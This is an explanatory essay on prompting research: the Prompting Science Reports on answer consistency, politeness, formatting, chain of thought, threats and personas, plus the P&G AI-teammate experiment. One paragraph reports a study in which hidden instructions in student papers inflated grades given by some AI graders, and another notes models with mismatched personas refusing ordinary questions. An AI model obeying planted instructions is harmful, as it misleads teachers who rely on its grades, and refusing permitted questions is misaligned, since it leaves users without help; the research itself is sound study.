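A language model can answer the same question differently each time, but many tests use only one answer per question. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each question 100 times with every prompt they compared. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the subject get about 65 percent of them right. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, neither of which was the most advanced model available.

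The researchers then scored each question by three standards. A model met the strictest if it was right all 100 times, the middle one if it was right at least 90 times, and the majority standard if it was right at least 51 times. A model that gets a question right 60 times in 100 meets only the majority standard. Which standard matters depends on how the model is used. A program that asks this model the question 100 times and takes the most common answer will nearly always be right, but a student who asks once has a 40 percent chance of getting a wrong answer.

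Developers often use looser standards. Under one, a question counts as solved if any of the 100 attempts is right. Under another, the most common answer has to be right, so 26 right answers are enough if the three wrong options get 25, 25 and 24.

With the benchmark's usual prompt, GPT-4o passed roughly 47 percent of the questions by the majority standard, 36 percent by the 90 percent standard and 30 percent by the strictest. On about one question in six, it was usually but not always right. The answers varied even though the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero.

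Meincke and colleagues also report that, by the strictest standard, neither model did significantly better than random guessing, which they put at 25 percent. That baseline is too high. Someone who guesses gets a quarter of four-option questions right on a single attempt, but if they guessed afresh each time, they would almost never get the same question right 51 times in 100, let alone every time. The drop from 47 to 30 percent is better evidence of how unreliable GPT-4o was.

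### Politeness and formatting

The first report compared the usual prompt, which tells the model to give its answer in a fixed format, with three others. One left out the formatting instruction, one began "Please answer the following question", and one began "I order you to answer the following question".

Being polite made almost no difference on average. The researchers compared "please" with "I order you" on both models by all three standards, and only one of the six comparisons showed a clear difference. In that comparison, GPT-4o-mini passed 6.6 percentage points more questions by the majority standard with "please", but this could be chance given how many comparisons they made.

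The choice between the two wordings made a large difference on some individual questions, though these effects cancelled out over the whole test. GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one wording on one question, and 63 points more often with the other wording on another. The researchers couldn't explain why, and a user can't know in advance which wording suits a question.

Rudeness did better in a Penn State study described in Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (2025). Very rude prompts produced correct answers 84.8 percent of the time, four percentage points more than very polite ones. The two results are compatible, since "I order you" is bossy, while the Penn State prompts were insulting ("Hey, gofer, figure this out"). The Penn State study also divided about 250 prompts among tones from polite to rude, so the four-point gap may come from just a few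 questions.

Formatting had a larger effect. Without the instruction to answer in a fixed format, the share of questions that the models got right every time fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The figures show no clear effect by the majority standard, although Meincke and colleagues conclude that formatting is consistently important. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent on questions they could already answer, without helping them answer others.

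### Reasoning steps, threats and expert roles

Telling a model to "think step by step", known as chain-of-thought prompting, was among the most common pieces of advice in 2023. Reasoning models, which came later, work through a problem before answering without being told to. According to Wharton Generative AI Labs, the second report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, found that the instruction modestly improved the average performance of older kinds of models but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained very little from it and took 20 to 80 percent longer to answer.

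The third report tested whether offering a model a tip or threatening it improves its answers. Users had long shared the tipping trick, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said in a May 2025 podcast that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Neither method significantly improved results on difficult tests. As with politeness, results on some questions changed by as much as 36 percent, according to Search Engine Journal, but nobody could predict which questions would be affected.

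The fourth report, *Playing Pretend*, which Lilach Mollick wrote with Savir Basil, Ina Shapiro and her three earlier co-authors, is about expert personas. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have encouraged users to assign roles such as "math teacher" or "tax expert". According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, the researchers tested this advice on six models with nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another. The prompts assigned the model the role of an expert in the question's subject, an expert in a different subject, a layperson or a child.

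Expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy compared with using no persona, even when a "physics expert" answered physics questions. The few improvements were small and limited to particular models. Less knowledgeable roles often reduced accuracy, and the toddler role did so in four of the six models. Models assigned the wrong expertise sometimes refused to answer because the question was outside their field, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

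*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), an April technical report that Lilach Mollick also co-authored, tested whether students could raise their grades by hiding instructions in papers graded by AI models. Over about 40,000 trials, most of the leading models gave nearly the same grades with the hidden instructions as without them, but Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to long instructions placed at the beginning or middle of longer papers. The much older GPT-4o mini raised the grades it gave by nearly 20 percentage points on average. Models that resisted the instructions almost never mentioned them, so a teacher using one would get a fair grade but would rarely learn that the student had tried to cheat.

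She also co-wrote *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which found that social persuasion can affect whether language models refuse a request, much as it affects people.

### What the results mean for the classroom prompts

Lilach and Ethan Mollick's own classroom prompts gave chatbots personas and told them to work step by step. But the reports on those two techniques measured how well models answer hard test questions, and none of the reports tested whether a prompt produces a better tutor.

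*Playing Pretend* is good evidence that personas don't reliably make a model's facts more accurate. But a persona can also be meant to shape how the model behaves, such as whether it is encouraging or sceptical and whether it lectures or asks questions. The upbeat tutor in *Instructors as Innovators* is an example, and the reports are not evidence for or against that use. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that personas are "still immensely useful" because they change the kind of response a user gets, but this was his opinion, not a test result.

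A teacher who adapts the tutor prompt therefore has little reason to add that the tutor is a world-class chemist. A narrow role could even lead the tutor to decline a student's question about physics.

A loss of accuracy matters less while a chatbot is playing a confused student, because it is supposed to seem ignorant. It could matter if the same chatbot then has to judge the real student's explanation. Primer gives that job to a separate coach, which should reduce the risk.

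The results on step-by-step prompting apply to only part of the tutor prompt. Having the model plan the lesson step by step made sense for GPT-4 in 2024, but with a reasoning model it probably adds little except waiting time. Most of the other steps organise the lesson for the student. Even a model that reasons well by itself needs instructions on the order the teacher wants, and the reports give no reason to remove those steps.

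For teachers, asking the same question 100 times may be a more useful practice than any finding about wording. *Instructors as Innovators* had already advised them to check that a prompt works every time. If an AI tutor gives away the answer in one conversation out of five, a teacher who tries it three times has about an even chance of missing the fault, but in a class of thirty it would affect about six students.

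*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* points out that many prompt libraries present prompts as reusable, although a prompt that works on one version of a model may fail on the next. The Mollicks had anticipated this problem by telling teachers to try their prompts on a different model, and the blueprints make it easier to write a new prompt.

### The experiment at Procter & Gamble

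The Prompting Science Reports tested models without anyone using them for real work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) studied company staff and asked how far AI can provide what people usually get from a colleague. The working paper had 776 participants. The version published in *Organization Science* in June 2026 has 791, apparently because it includes 15 people who didn't complete the surveys.

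The participants worked at P&G, either in research and development (R&D) or on the commercial side. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, they worked on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. They came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. The best proposals would go to the heads of their units, which gave participants a reason to try hard.

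The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side, as P&G's early product teams usually do. The AI was GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July workshop. Experts who didn't know how each proposal was produced rated its quality from 1 to 10, and each proposal received more than three ratings on average. The results below come from the journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*.

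| Condition | Proposals | Quality compared with working alone without AI | Share in the top 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8 percent |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5 percent |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 standard deviations | 7.7 percent |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 standard deviations | 15.0 percent |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. For people working alone, AI raised the ratings of their work by about 9.6 percent, and adding a colleague raised them by about 6.3 percent. The estimates are too imprecise to show that AI and a colleague are equally good, but AI clearly helped people who worked alone.

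The evidence that AI helps pairs is weaker. Pairs with AI scored only about 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They also produced the largest share of top proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI was again not statistically significant. The paper nevertheless describes their share of top proposals as a sign that AI and teamwork are especially powerful together.

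AI improved people's initial ideas but didn't help them choose among them. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for people with AI and 20 percent for a random choice. The AI groups still produced better proposals because their ideas were better on average. The authors suggest that a chatbot tends to agree where a colleague would object, or that people judge ideas less well when they haven't fully thought them through themselves.

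### What happened to specialists' expertise

The experts also rated how technical each proposal was. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed market-oriented ones. With AI, the difference between the two groups disappeared. More technical proposals were no better or worse than less technical ones, so moving outside their field didn't make people's proposals worse.

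Pairs' proposals were also more likely to fall between the technical and the commercial when they used AI. Without it, their proposals tended to be one or the other, probably because one partner's view had prevailed.

AI also helped people who rarely worked on new products. Working alone with AI, they scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than similar colleagues without it, and did about as well as pairs without AI that included someone experienced.

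These results don't show that anyone learned another field. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, so a commercial specialist's technical ideas may have been largely GPT-4's. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ask whether AI builds knowledge or only gives people temporary access to it. Temporary access may be enough for a company that wants a good proposal by the end of the day, but it would be a poor result in education, as it was for the students who used the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish maths trial.

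### The suggested prompts made no difference

Lilach and Ethan Mollick contributed to the training in prompting, according to the paper's contribution statement. Everyone in the AI groups had an hour of training and received a document of recommended prompts for their kind of work. Only 38 percent used those prompts, and the others did just as well.

The authors infer that AI's benefits don't depend on specific prompting techniques, which fits the Prompting Science Reports. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because participants chose whether to use the prompts, and those who ignored them may have needed them least. Since everyone with AI had also attended the training, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the AI.

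### Limits and a later experiment

The study covers one company, one kind of task and one day of online work by people who mostly didn't know each other. The participants had little experience of prompting, and the AI wasn't designed for groups. Four of the authors worked at P&G, which gave money to the Harvard institute where several of the others worked. The researchers registered their main questions in advance, which limited their freedom to choose results afterwards, but they added their analysis of top proposals later.

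AI made proposals more than twice as long, and longer text may look better to judges, but length probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Among people without AI, length had no relation to quality ratings, and the five short ideas that people began with were already better in the AI groups. The AI-assisted proposals were also more similar in meaning, which could matter to a company that wants a wide range of ideas.

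People who worked alone with AI reported a rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement 0.46 standard deviations larger than people who worked alone without it, and a larger fall in anxiety and frustration. But participants had signed up for a programme to learn about AI, so some of those who spent the day without it may have been disappointed. The experiment also took only a day, so it can't show whether the excitement lasts.

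In a later paper, *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested when teams should use AI. They gave 148 three-person teams a product-design task with 15 minutes to find ideas, 15 to select and develop them, and 10 to review. Teams that had AI while finding ideas started the selection stage with about 20 distinct ideas instead of 4, and experts rated their final proposals 0.83 standard deviations above those of teams without AI. Teams that had AI only during selection submitted more proposals, but not detectably better ones.

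That is a much clearer benefit for teams than at P&G. One likely reason is that the P&G researchers had everyone produce exactly five ideas, to separate the quality of ideas from their number. This ruled out the main advantage Huang and colleagues found, which was having many more ideas to choose from. Their result also suggests that teams should use AI while looking for ideas, and compare the ideas before developing any.

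Huang and colleagues also had ten language models judge the proposals. Their ratings showed the benefit of having AI but not the disadvantage of getting it late. At P&G, AI ratings had agreed with the human experts' results. That agreement is reassuring about the main effect, but AI ratings might miss subtler differences.
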